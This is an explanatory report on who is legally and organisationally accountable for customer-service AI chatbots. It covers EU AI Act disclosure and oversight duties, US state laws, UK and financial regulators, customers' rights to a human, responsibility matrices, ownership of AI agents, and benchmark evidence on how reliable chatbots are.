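The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. The retailer that licensed a ready-made chatbot for its help page is therefore normally a deployer, and its vendor is the provider. The retailer doesn't need technical control over the chatbot to be a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is enough that a business decides whether, why and how to use a system. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably rely on them.

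Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider to design a chatbot so that people know they are interacting with AI. The provider is usually the vendor. This is sensible because a vendor can build a notice into every copy of its product, so hundreds of shops don't each have to remember to add one.

The notice must be clear and must appear by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission says that a line in the terms and conditions, a general statement that a website's services use AI, or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough on its own. One prominent notice is usually enough, but customers will probably need reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling and financial advice. The chatbot must also identify itself when a customer asks what it is or seems confused about it. Providers can omit the notice if the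 use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, and it gives helpdesk chatbots as an example that does not qualify.

The duty in Article 50(1) applies only when the AI itself communicates with the customer. If a service employee reviews a drafted reply and sends it (a human in the loop), the customer is dealing with the employee, and the vendor does not have to provide a notice. The duty still applies if a supervisor merely could step into the chatbot's conversations (a human on the loop). The guidelines require that employees have "properly reviewed" the replies, which suggests that approving every draft without reading it would not count.

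The duty also does not cover programs that choose prewritten answers by fixed rules, because the Act does not treat them as AI. If Air Canada's chatbot worked this way, Article 50(1) would not have covered it, although Moffatt's loss would have been the same.

An AI agent has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. In the EU, a chatbot like BMW Toronto's Quinn would have to disclose that it is software to negotiate lawfully with customers. But disclosure would not have made Quinn's offer more accurate. A chatbot that discloses that it is AI complies with Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act even if it then gives a customer a false return period. The ban on misleading commercial practices, which Aesthetify broke, applies separately.

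Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, and those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers have their own transparency duties, mainly for deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published text that no person has reviewed. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines don't go to customers, who have to seek compensation under other law, such as the rules on misrepresentation or, for some kinds of physical damage, the EU Product Liability Directive.

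### When the retailer becomes the provider

Most shops put their own name on the chat window. For an ordinary chatbot, this alone probably doesn't make them providers, because the Act's definition also requires the business to have developed the system or had it developed. The European Commission gives two examples of companies that count as providers. One builds a chatbot in-house. The other modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The vendor remains the provider if its customers connect the chatbot to their existing processes without modifying it.

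The retailer falls between these examples. It uploaded help articles and wrote instructions, but it did not retrain anything. The vendor designed the product to accept such material, so the retailer most likely remains a deployer. The Dutch law firm Law & More takes a similar view in *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's language model and offers it under its own name will often be the provider, while one that uses a vendor's ready-made chatbot is usually a deployer.

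Aesthetify, the German company whose chatbot invented medical qualifications, might itself now be responsible for the AI notice. It would be if the outside firm it hired built the chatbot specially for it, because Aesthetify would then have had a system developed and put it into service under its own name. Small businesses that commission a custom chatbot may not realise that this duty falls on them.

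Vendors have begun to publish how they divide responsibilities with their customers. Talkative's *Transparency statement for the EU AI Act* describes the company as the provider of its chat and voice products and its customers as the deployers. botBrains also accepts the role of provider and tells users about the AI wherever it controls what they see, such as in the chat window, but customers who connect the AI agent to their own email or ticketing systems take on the Article 50 duties.

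That division of work is practical because botBrains may not control how an email looks when it reaches the customer. But a vendor probably can't shed its legal duty this way. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to ensure that people receive the information, whoever the deployer is. The retailer should still check that the notice appears, since customers will blame the retailer if it doesn't.

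The Act is much stricter when a business puts its name on a high-risk system, meaning one with a sensitive use such as credit scoring. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a business that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, although the parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract. A business also becomes the provider if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the retailer started using its support chatbot to decide which customers could be trusted to pay in instalments, it would take on the full duties of a provider.

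The original vendor would then have to supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and give the retailer access for testing. This would help businesses that, as Reed and colleagues described, never learn about weaknesses further up the supply chain. But the vendor has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a company that sells support chatbots has a strong reason to do so.

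### Why most support chatbots escape the oversight rules

The Act's human oversight duties, in Articles 14 and 26, apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI in regulated products, such as lifts, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list is exhaustive and does not include answering customers' questions.

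The EU AI Act lists evaluating a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this from customer support around a loan. Under the draft, a chatbot is not high-risk if it explains the terms on an application form or shows applicants how particular answers might affect their chances. Systems that handle complaints about a refusal or personalise marketing offers are not high-risk either, as long as they play no part in assessing anyone's creditworthiness.

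Suppose the retailer lets customers pay for the $400 coffee machine in instalments. A chatbot that explains the payment plan is not high-risk, but an AI system that assesses whether a customer is likely to keep up the payments probably is, because the Commission counts consumer credit as an essential service.

The retailer could not easily avoid this result. Splitting the work between two programs would not help, because the Commission treats programs as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. Having an employee approve each application would not help either, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The employee's role could at most help show that the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task, and that argument fails if the system profiles people. A clause in the vendor's contract ruling out high-risk uses offers little protection if the vendor's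 own marketing promotes them, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm points out in *The Commission's new Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Private companies' systems that are on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Because vendors constantly revise AI products, this exemption may not last long.

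The same regulation weakened one of the few duties that apply to everyone. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The retailer should therefore help employees understand the chatbot they use or supervise, but it does not have to bring them to a particular standard.

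The AI Act does not require the retailer to have anyone watching its support chatbot. The retailer's main reason to do so is its liability for what the chatbot tells customers. That may be enough to persuade a large airline with lawyers, but a small shop that has never had a complaint could easily conclude that the law requires nothing of it.

### Must a deployer carry out the oversight that the provider specifies?

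The oversight rules are still worth understanding because some customer-facing systems assess credit, and because the rules give the most detailed legal account of what oversight should involve. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

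Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that there is a large gap here. On their reading, providers must tell deployers which measures to take, but "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". They also argue that the duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and that the duty to monitor the system requires deployers only to observe it passively and suspend it if a risk appears. If they are right, a lender could buy a credit-scoring system whose provider specifies that a trained employee must review every refusal, and then skip the reviews.

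The wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page does not support so strong a conclusion. Under paragraph 1, deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures. Paragraph 3 of Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This leaves the lender free to decide which employees review the refusals and how to arrange their work, but it suggests that the lender must still review them.

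The Act also requires deployers to assess a credit-scoring system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this assessment must cover the oversight measures implemented according to the instructions. RTR, the Austrian regulator, also reads paragraph 1 as a duty to take the measures necessary for using the system as instructed. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change that paragraph.

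Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

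Gardhouse and colleagues argue more persuasively that much depends on the provider. If the instructions call only for "appropriate human review", the lender can largely decide what that means, and a vendor that wants sales has little incentive to demand expensive checking. They also doubt that anyone can oversee AI agents in the way Article 14 assumes, because agents may act too quickly for people to follow and take irreversible steps. This is a serious worry for agents in general, but less so for one that issues refunds, since the retailer can hold the payments for review.

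### State laws in the United States

American rules on customer-facing AI come mostly from the states. When Utah's legislature was considering one of the earliest, The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) explained that it would, for example, hold the company behind a chatbot responsible if the chatbot misled a consumer into buying a product.

Utah replaced that law a year later with *S.B. 226*, which took effect on 7 May 2025. A company accused of breaking a consumer protection statute cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or contributed to the violation. The rule covers acts as well as statements, so it also applies when an AI agent charges a customer's card without permission. The rule is now in chapter 13-77 of the *Utah Code*, parts of which the legislature amended in 2026.

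Utah's rule covers only statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not have helped someone like Moffatt, who had a claim for negligent misrepresentation. It also takes away an excuse without creating a new offence, so the state must still prove a violation. Parts of Utah's main consumer statute cover only knowing or intentional deception, so a company might still argue that it did not know what its chatbot was telling people.

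California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further by barring defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, much as Aesthetify argued in Hamm. It applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI alleged to have caused harm, so it covers the model developer, the vendor and the deploying business.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. If a customer in California sued the retailer over the sixty-day answer, the retailer could not blame the chatbot itself, but it could still blame the vendor for its faulty search.

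State rules on disclosure are weaker than the EU's. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, Utah requires a business selling to consumers to disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer asks. People in occupations that require a state licence or certificate must disclose it unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions. A Utah shop could therefore use a chatbot with a human name to sell coffee machines and disclose that it is software only to customers who ask.

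Businesses have an incentive to do more, because the safe harbour in Counsel Stack's *§ 13-77-104* (2026) protects them from enforcement of the disclosure rules if their AI identifies itself clearly from the start. Under Counsel Stack's *§ 13-77-105* (2026), violating the chapter also violates the state's general ban on deceptive sales practices. The safe harbour covers only the failure to disclose, so it would not excuse a false answer about returns.

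Two other states prohibit deceptive uses of bots. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to sell things online with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, though clear disclosure avoids liability. Because the law requires intent, it is difficult to enforce against a company that merely neglected to mention its chatbot. Maine's 2025 law doesn't require intent, and prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. A chatbot that negotiated under the name Quinn would probably break Maine's rule.

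These state laws have an uncertain future because the federal government wants a single national policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, so businesses have to comply with the state rules unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. An attempt in Congress failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

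### Consumer and financial regulators

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its consumer law already prohibits misleading customers, whatever technology a business uses. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces that law, said in its 2026 guidance on AI agents that a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The authority also advises businesses to be open about using AI, monitor how the agent performs and correct problems quickly.

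Companies have a strong reason to follow this advice, because since April 2025 the authority has been able to fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. Under the guidance, the regulator would hold the retailer responsible for the wrong return period, even though the vendor's faulty search caused the error. How much the retailer can recover from the vendor depends on their contract.

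Financial firms have to do more, because their regulators already expected them to supervise what employees told customers. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded them in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI, including tools from vendors, as they do to any other technology. A firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI wrote them.

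The amount of human review required depends on the size of the audience. FINRA normally treats a written message that reaches no more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as correspondence, which firms can check by sampling after it has gone out. If the message reaches more people, a qualified supervisor usually has to approve it in advance. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a newsletter, because a chatbot writes to each customer separately but may give thousands of them nearly the same answer.

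FINRA has suggested that firms using AI agents consider where to place a human in the loop and how to track what the agents do. This doesn't require firms to approve every action, but a brokerage that let its chatbot run unsupervised would have trouble showing that it had a reasonable system of supervision. A kitchen-appliance retailer has no comparable duty to supervise its chatbot.

### When a customer can insist on a person

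Neither the EU nor the United States gives customers a general right to talk to a human instead of a chatbot, but several European rules create a right to do so under particular conditions.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

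Article 22 gives most chatbot customers little protection. The sixty-day answer gave the customer false information but was not a decision about her. If an AI agent refused her a refund, she could argue that it had decided on her legal rights under the contract, but it is unclear whether a dispute over one coffee machine would qualify. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a much clearer case, which the regulation's preamble gives as an example.

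A company also cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee rubber-stamp the result. European data protection authorities require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The article can apply to suppliers too. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily.

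EU rules on financial services sold at a distance give consumers a right that fits chatbots much better. Since 19 June 2026, a consumer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. She does not have to show that the AI made a decision about her or that its answer was wrong.

Spain has gone furthest in regulating ordinary customer service. Its Law 10/2025 applies to large companies, broadly those with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover, and to suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and transport. These businesses may not rely solely on automated answering for customer service, and they must let customers speak to a person if they ask. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. The law came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies a year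 to adapt, so many must comply by the end of December 2026.

A right of this kind would have helped the customer with the coffee machine only if she had doubted the chatbot's answer. She had no reason to, and neither did Moffatt. Rights to human contact help people who are stuck in a conversation or already know that something has gone wrong, but they do much less for someone who has received a wrong answer that sounds confident and plausible.

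| Rule | Whom it binds | Disclosure of AI | Human review | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider, usually the vendor | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Both | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk, from December 2027) | Provider, usually the vendor | No | Design must allow for it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (high-risk, from December 2027) | Deployer, usually the deploying business | Yes, for decisions about people | Yes | No |
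| Utah, chapter 13-77 | Mainly the deploying business | When asked, and in some regulated work | No | No |
| California, AB 316 | Both | No | No | No |
| California, bot law | Mainly the deploying business | Needed to avoid intentional deception | No | No |
| Maine, chatbot law | Deploying business | Yes, if customers could take it for a human | No | No |
| UK consumer law and guidance on AI agents | Deploying business | Advised | Monitoring advised | No |
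| FINRA rules | Deploying business (brokerage firms) | No specific rule | Yes, depending on the audience | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Deploying business, sometimes the supplier of a score | No | On request, for significant automated decisions | On request, for the same decisions |
| EU rules on distance financial services | Deploying business | No | No | Yes, on request |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Deploying business (large companies and basic services) | No | No | Yes, on request |

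## Who inside a company is accountable for what its AI says?

Courts and regulators mostly hold the business that deploys a chatbot responsible for its wrong answers, but someone there still has to find out what happened, fix the problem and, if necessary, switch the chatbot off. Most large companies say that a senior person or group is accountable for AI in general, though their executives often disagree about who it is. There is much less evidence on whether anyone is accountable for a particular chatbot.

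### How companies assign ownership

The simplest arrangement is a named business owner, a manager in the department that uses the system. At the retailer, this would be the head of customer service. Gladly (2026), which sells customer service software, reports that the best-performing programmes have a single named owner inside the customer service team, who reviews the AI's performance weekly and has the authority to change it. This person sees what customers are asking and hears when policies or promotions change, so they would have had the best chance of noticing the retailer's old Christmas article. Gladly relies on its own data, though, and companies that appoint such an owner may be better run in other ways.

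Other companies use a central committee. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found that 39% of organisations had one. At the staffing company Randstad, a case study in the report, a steering committee decides strategy and confirms changes to the AI policy, a working group handles daily operations, and a separate board considers ethical questions. A committee can compare systems across departments and refuse a risky one, but it is unlikely to notice that a help article is out of date.

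A third option is to require lawyers or compliance staff to approve a system before launch, which gives somebody outside the department the power to block it. This works better for an advertisement, which stays the same after approval, than for a chatbot, whose answers can change within days.

Fuelle and Sentinella asked which function had primary responsibility for AI governance. Privacy and legal teams each had it at 22% of organisations, IT had it at 17%, and marketing had it at none. The data come from a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so the results may overstate the role of privacy teams. Respondents were more confident of complying with the EU AI Act where privacy teams had primary responsibility (67%) than where IT did (36%). Fuelle and Sentinella conclude that privacy is the better choice, but confidence is weak evidence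 of compliance, particularly if privacy staff were rating their own work.

IT and the department that uses the tool can also share ownership. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that small and medium-sized companies give each AI agent a business owner and a technical owner. The retailer's IT manager would look after the connection to the order records, and the head of customer service would decide what the chatbot should tell people. This works only if the two agree which of them is accountable to the customer.

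IT often has more influence because it controls AI purchases. According to Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), 42% of organisations leave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. Schellman is a certification firm, and its article gives no sample size.

### How many companies have named an owner?

Published estimates of the share of CEOs who are in charge of AI range from about a quarter to three quarters, largely because researchers asked about different things.

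The most relevant survey question comes from KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. KPMG, which sells advice on AI governance, asked, "Who is ultimately accountable for business decisions informed or executed using AI outputs?" Of the respondents, 24% said the CEO or executive committee, and 29% said a named senior executive. Many others said their organisations relied on department heads, committees or shared accountability. Yet 75% said their CEO actively owned AI as a strategic priority, so many of those CEOs are apparently not the ones accountable for decisions made with it.

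The figures are higher when the question is about strategy and spending. In BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead*, nearly three quarters of CEOs call themselves their organisation's main decision maker on AI. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), based on interviews with 306 leaders responsible for corporate AI strategy, reports that the CEO is in charge of major AI investments at 40% of organisations. But a CEO who approves a chatbot's budget has not necessarily agreed to explain what it tells customers.

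Executives are also unsure who is in charge of AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 34% of top executives found it consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members and 57% of managers below the top level. The figures come from Pearl Meyer's *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (2026), which had 116 respondents in total, so the exact gaps between groups are unreliable.

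The consultancy's previous poll needs even more caution because only 11 board members took part, according to Pearl Meyer's *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (2026). *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports the poll's headline finding that 90% of board members thought responsibility for leading AI belonged with top executives and their direct reports, while the executives themselves were divided.

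BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) comes closest to counting named owners. BSI, a British standards body that sells certification, reports that 63% of longer-established organisations have a dedicated person or team ensuring that their use of AI complies with the rules, against 41% of those less than five years old. Its count would include a company whose compliance officer had never looked at its chatbot. None of these figures measures how many companies have named an owner for each system.

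### A responsibility matrix for the retailer

Companies can set out the details in a responsibility matrix, a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Managers often call it a RACI chart, after the initials of those four roles. "Responsible" here only means doing the work, while the accountable person answers for the result, even if others do all the work. Several people can share the work or give advice, but each task should have exactly one accountable person, because two may each assume that the other is handling it.

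In the retailer's matrix, the chatbot manager could be an experienced service employee with some hours set aside for the job each week.

| Task | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the knowledge base correct | Help-page editor | Head of customer service | Commercial manager, who sets the returns policy | Service employees |
| Writing the chatbot's instructions | Chatbot manager | Head of customer service | Legal adviser, vendor | Service employees |
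| Approving the launch | Chatbot manager, who runs the tests | Managing director | Head of customer service, legal adviser, IT manager | Service employees, vendor |
| Monitoring conversations | Chatbot manager, shift supervisors | Head of customer service | IT manager, vendor | Managing director |
| Handling complaints about answers | Service employees | Head of customer service | Legal adviser, if there is a dispute | Chatbot manager, help-page editor |
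| Shutting the chatbot down | Supervisor on duty | Head of customer service | Nobody | IT manager, vendor, managing director |

The commercial manager is in the first row because the editor cannot correct an article without knowing that the policy has changed. If the editor had checked with the commercial manager in January, the editor would probably have removed the Christmas extension.

The head of customer service chose the product, so the managing director approves the launch instead. Schellman warns that people who assess the risk of their own purchase have an incentive to see it as low.

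The supervisor does not have to consult anyone before shutting down the chatbot. If it starts promising free coffee machines at nine in the evening, the supervisor should be able to switch it off immediately and explain later.

The vendor never appears as accountable. It may have to repair a faulty search, but someone at the retailer still has to report the fault, follow up on the repair and deal with the customer in the meantime.

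When the customer complains about her return, a service employee passes the complaint to the chatbot manager, who traces the answer to the old article. The editor removes the article. The head of customer service decides what to offer the customer and has to explain to the managing director why the article was still there.

A larger company would divide the chatbot manager's job. Intercom's *2026 customer service planning series* describes four roles: an operations lead who reviews conversations and sets limits, a knowledge manager who maintains the content, a designer who shapes replies and hand-offs, and a specialist who builds actions such as refunds. It recommends that companies that cannot hire four people start by assigning each role's core duties to somebody for five to ten hours a week. Together, the four roles would take up between half and all of a full-time job, which is a lot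 for a small shop that bought a chatbot to save labour.

### Where the matrix fails

A matrix divides the work into tasks, but several tasks can contribute to a single answer. Suppose the editor left an ambiguous heading on an article, the vendor's search ranked that article too highly, and the chatbot manager had instructed the chatbot to sound reassuring. All three might have contributed to the answer of sixty days, yet the editor, vendor and manager could each argue that their own part was reasonable. The retailer could add a row for "what the chatbot tells customers" and make the head of customer service accountable for it, whatever caused the error.

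An owner may also lack the power to act. The matrix makes the head of customer service accountable for shutdown, but that person can't switch the chatbot off if only the IT manager has the password, and may not be free to if the managing director objects whenever the telephone queue gets longer. In KPMG's survey, 35% said it was very clear how easily staff could intervene in or pause AI-driven decisions, while 27% said it was unclear or that there were gaps. The retailer can test its own arrangements by asking a supervisor to switch the chatbot off on a quiet evening.

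Supervisors need time to correct an AI's answers as much as they need permission. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, discuss the idea of a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to make it properly. Their own study is about AI coding tools, but a supervisor who is allowed to correct any of two thousand chats a day and has time to read only twenty is in much the same position.

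The worst failure is for a company to blame an employee for a tool they did not choose. Farrag and Saber call this a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for when the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A service employee who sends a customer the AI's draft about sixty days is an obvious candidate for this blame, even though other people chose the software, wrote the article and set how many replies employees must send an hour.

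*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues for a fairer principle: the person who sets an AI agent's task and limits must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. At the retailer, this points to the head of customer service and the managing director. It doesn't excuse an employee who ignores an obvious error, but the inquiry should not be limited to whoever sent the message.

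Records can make this kind of blame easier. Farrag and Saber examined 121 documents about coding tools and the platforms they work on, and found no documented record that would show whether users had done the checking that the suppliers' terms require. The systems record that somebody approved a change, but not what that person understood. Helpdesk software that logs only who sent a reply would have the same weakness, because the log would be the same whether the employee had checked the returns policy or had only eight seconds to read the draft.

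### Owners for AI agents

AI agents can be easy to create, which makes it harder to keep track of who owns them. Elsayed and Jones interviewed practitioners who worked with companies that were expanding their use of agents, and some of these companies had thousands. Employees without technical training had built agents with simple tools, and nobody was monitoring many of these agents. Agents usually run with their creator's access rights, so an agent built by a senior employee can expose information to colleagues who are not allowed to see it.

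The practitioners wanted every agent to have a clear human owner who could stop it, but they said it was difficult to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions. Almost all of them thought companies should begin with an inventory of their agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. For example, a service employee at the retailer might build an agent to send apology vouchers and then leave the company. Without an inventory, the agent might keep sending vouchers for months before anybody asked who owned it.

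In the accompanying survey, about 80% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of records that trace an agent's reasoning and sources. Elsayed and Jones report only the share who gave human oversight of high-impact decisions the top rating, 40%, so the figures are not evidence that executives prefer automatic controls to people. Their employer sells governance software, and they suggest that such software should generate each agent's documentation. The need for an inventory is still convincing, because a company cannot assign an owner to an agent it does not know about.

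An inventory doesn't solve the problem of scale, because a manager listed as the owner of three hundred agents cannot follow what each one is doing. Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of their oversight in advance, by setting the rules an agent must follow and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. People would then revise those rules after inspecting what happened. An owner can reasonably answer for a rule that no voucher may exceed $20 without approval, even without having seen each voucher, but somebody still has to check that the agent follows the rule.

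### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can hire auditors to certify their compliance. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign roles and authority. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, two assignments are compulsory: someone must ensure that the company's AI management system conforms to the standard, and someone must report to top management on how well it performs. Schellman lists a written assignment of roles among the core documents.

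The company decides most of the rest. Vanta's *Introduction to ISO 42001* explains that organisations define roles based on their own needs, policies, objectives and risks, and BSI notes that they need not appoint a dedicated AI executive. The retailer could give both compulsory assignments to a compliance manager who has nothing to do with the chatbot. An auditor might well ask who looks after the chatbot, but a certificate does not guarantee that one person is accountable for what it says or can turn it off.

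The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and offers no certification. According to a summary by the AI security company WitnessAI, the framework makes executive leadership responsible for the risks of developing and deploying AI. It also calls for clear, documented roles and for assigned responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended. The deactivation provision is closest to what the retailer needs, but NIST leaves each company to decide which executive is responsible, how much that executive may delegate and who can deactivate a system.

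### One executive or an owner in each department?

An executive with authority over the whole company can settle disputes between departments and stop a system even if its users like it. Verdantix warns that involving many stakeholders in AI investment decisions can slow those decisions and weaken accountability. IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, also argues for clear executive ownership.

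KPMG reports that 14% of organisations with clear accountability had reached the stage of established returns on AI, compared with 4% of the others. But its chart compares companies where the CEO is accountable with companies where the CEO is less accountable or not accountable. A company with a clearly accountable chief operating officer could therefore be counted in the second group. Successful AI programmes may also attract the CEO's attention. Financial returns are also weak evidence of whether a chatbot gives correct answers.

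The main argument for departmental ownership is that people need local knowledge to spot many errors. A chief AI officer is unlikely to know that the Christmas returns offer has ended. The officer also has a conflict of interest. BSI finds that companies typically create this post to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption, so the executive who ought to stop a bad chatbot may be the one whose success depends on launching more. Department heads have a similar problem if the chatbot is keeping their costs down, so neither arrangement works well unless someone else can object.

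Schellman calls reliance on a lone decision maker a "single point of failure", but still recommends giving one executive ultimate accountability, with IT, legal, security and the departments contributing their expertise. BSI says there is little evidence that any accountability model consistently outperforms the others or prevents more failures. On the available evidence, it seems best for a department to own each customer-facing system and for an executive to keep an inventory of the systems, set minimum tests and be able to overrule the department. People who know the relevant policies, such as the returns policy, would then make the routine decisions, and someone outside the department could still stop a chatbot.

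In a small shop, the managing director may also run customer service and write the help pages, so the roles cannot be separated this neatly. Koch and Wellbrock's one-page charter for each agent would probably be enough. It lists the agent's owner, what the agent may and may not do, and how to shut it down. The shop should also name a deputy who can switch the chatbot off when the owner is on holiday.

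## How do people supervise AI in customer service?

The manager accountable for a chatbot cannot read everything it writes. *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the American insurer Guardian Life will use AI agents for about a million calls a year, as well as for payments and claim checks. If each call lasted ten minutes, listening to them all would occupy about a hundred full-time employees. People therefore mostly supervise the AI before it deals with anyone, by testing it and limiting what it can do, or afterwards, by reading a small share of its conversations. Firm limits are probably the most dependable measure, because they work even when nobody notices a mistake.

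### Testing before launch

Before the retailer puts its chatbot on the help page, the chatbot manager could test it on two hundred questions from old emails, after asking the commercial manager for the correct answers. The test should also include questions the chatbot ought to decline and messages that press it for a discount.

Asking each question once isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, or fail when a customer words it differently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which counted a model as reliable on a group only if it answered all four questions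 correctly four times each.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, mostly failed the same few questions every time. One round of testing would expose errors like these. But across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes answered correctly. The retailer could easily miss such errors unless it asks each question several times.

These percentages don't predict how often a support chatbot will be wrong. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, most of the wrong answers involved images, and the models had no company documents to consult. Even on text-only questions, nine leading models scored only 83% to 97% when every answer in a group had to be right.

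### How AI agents perform in customer service tests

Researchers test AI agents by having them talk to simulated customers, look up records and make changes through software. Sierra, which supplies Guardian's agents, produces a widely used series of these tests called τ-bench. Sierra says the latest version adds voice conversations and large collections of internal company documents. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* reports independent results for the version's banking tasks, in which an agent must find the relevant rules and then carry out several steps. At the start of December 2026, the best model completed 51.3% of these tasks.

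Scores depend heavily on the test. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test from Salesforce, sixteen systems completed between 64% and 84% of 555 business tasks. Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas, with an average score of 56% and a top score of 68%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest overall, but it does worse than Google's Gemini 4 models on Kelly and colleagues' questions, so newer models may well score higher on the Salesforce test.

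Consistency is also a problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.2% of the tasks. Guy (2026) reports a larger drop in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. On Microsoft's test of 507 business workflows, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time on a single attempt, but only 47.5% of the time when all twenty attempts had to succeed.

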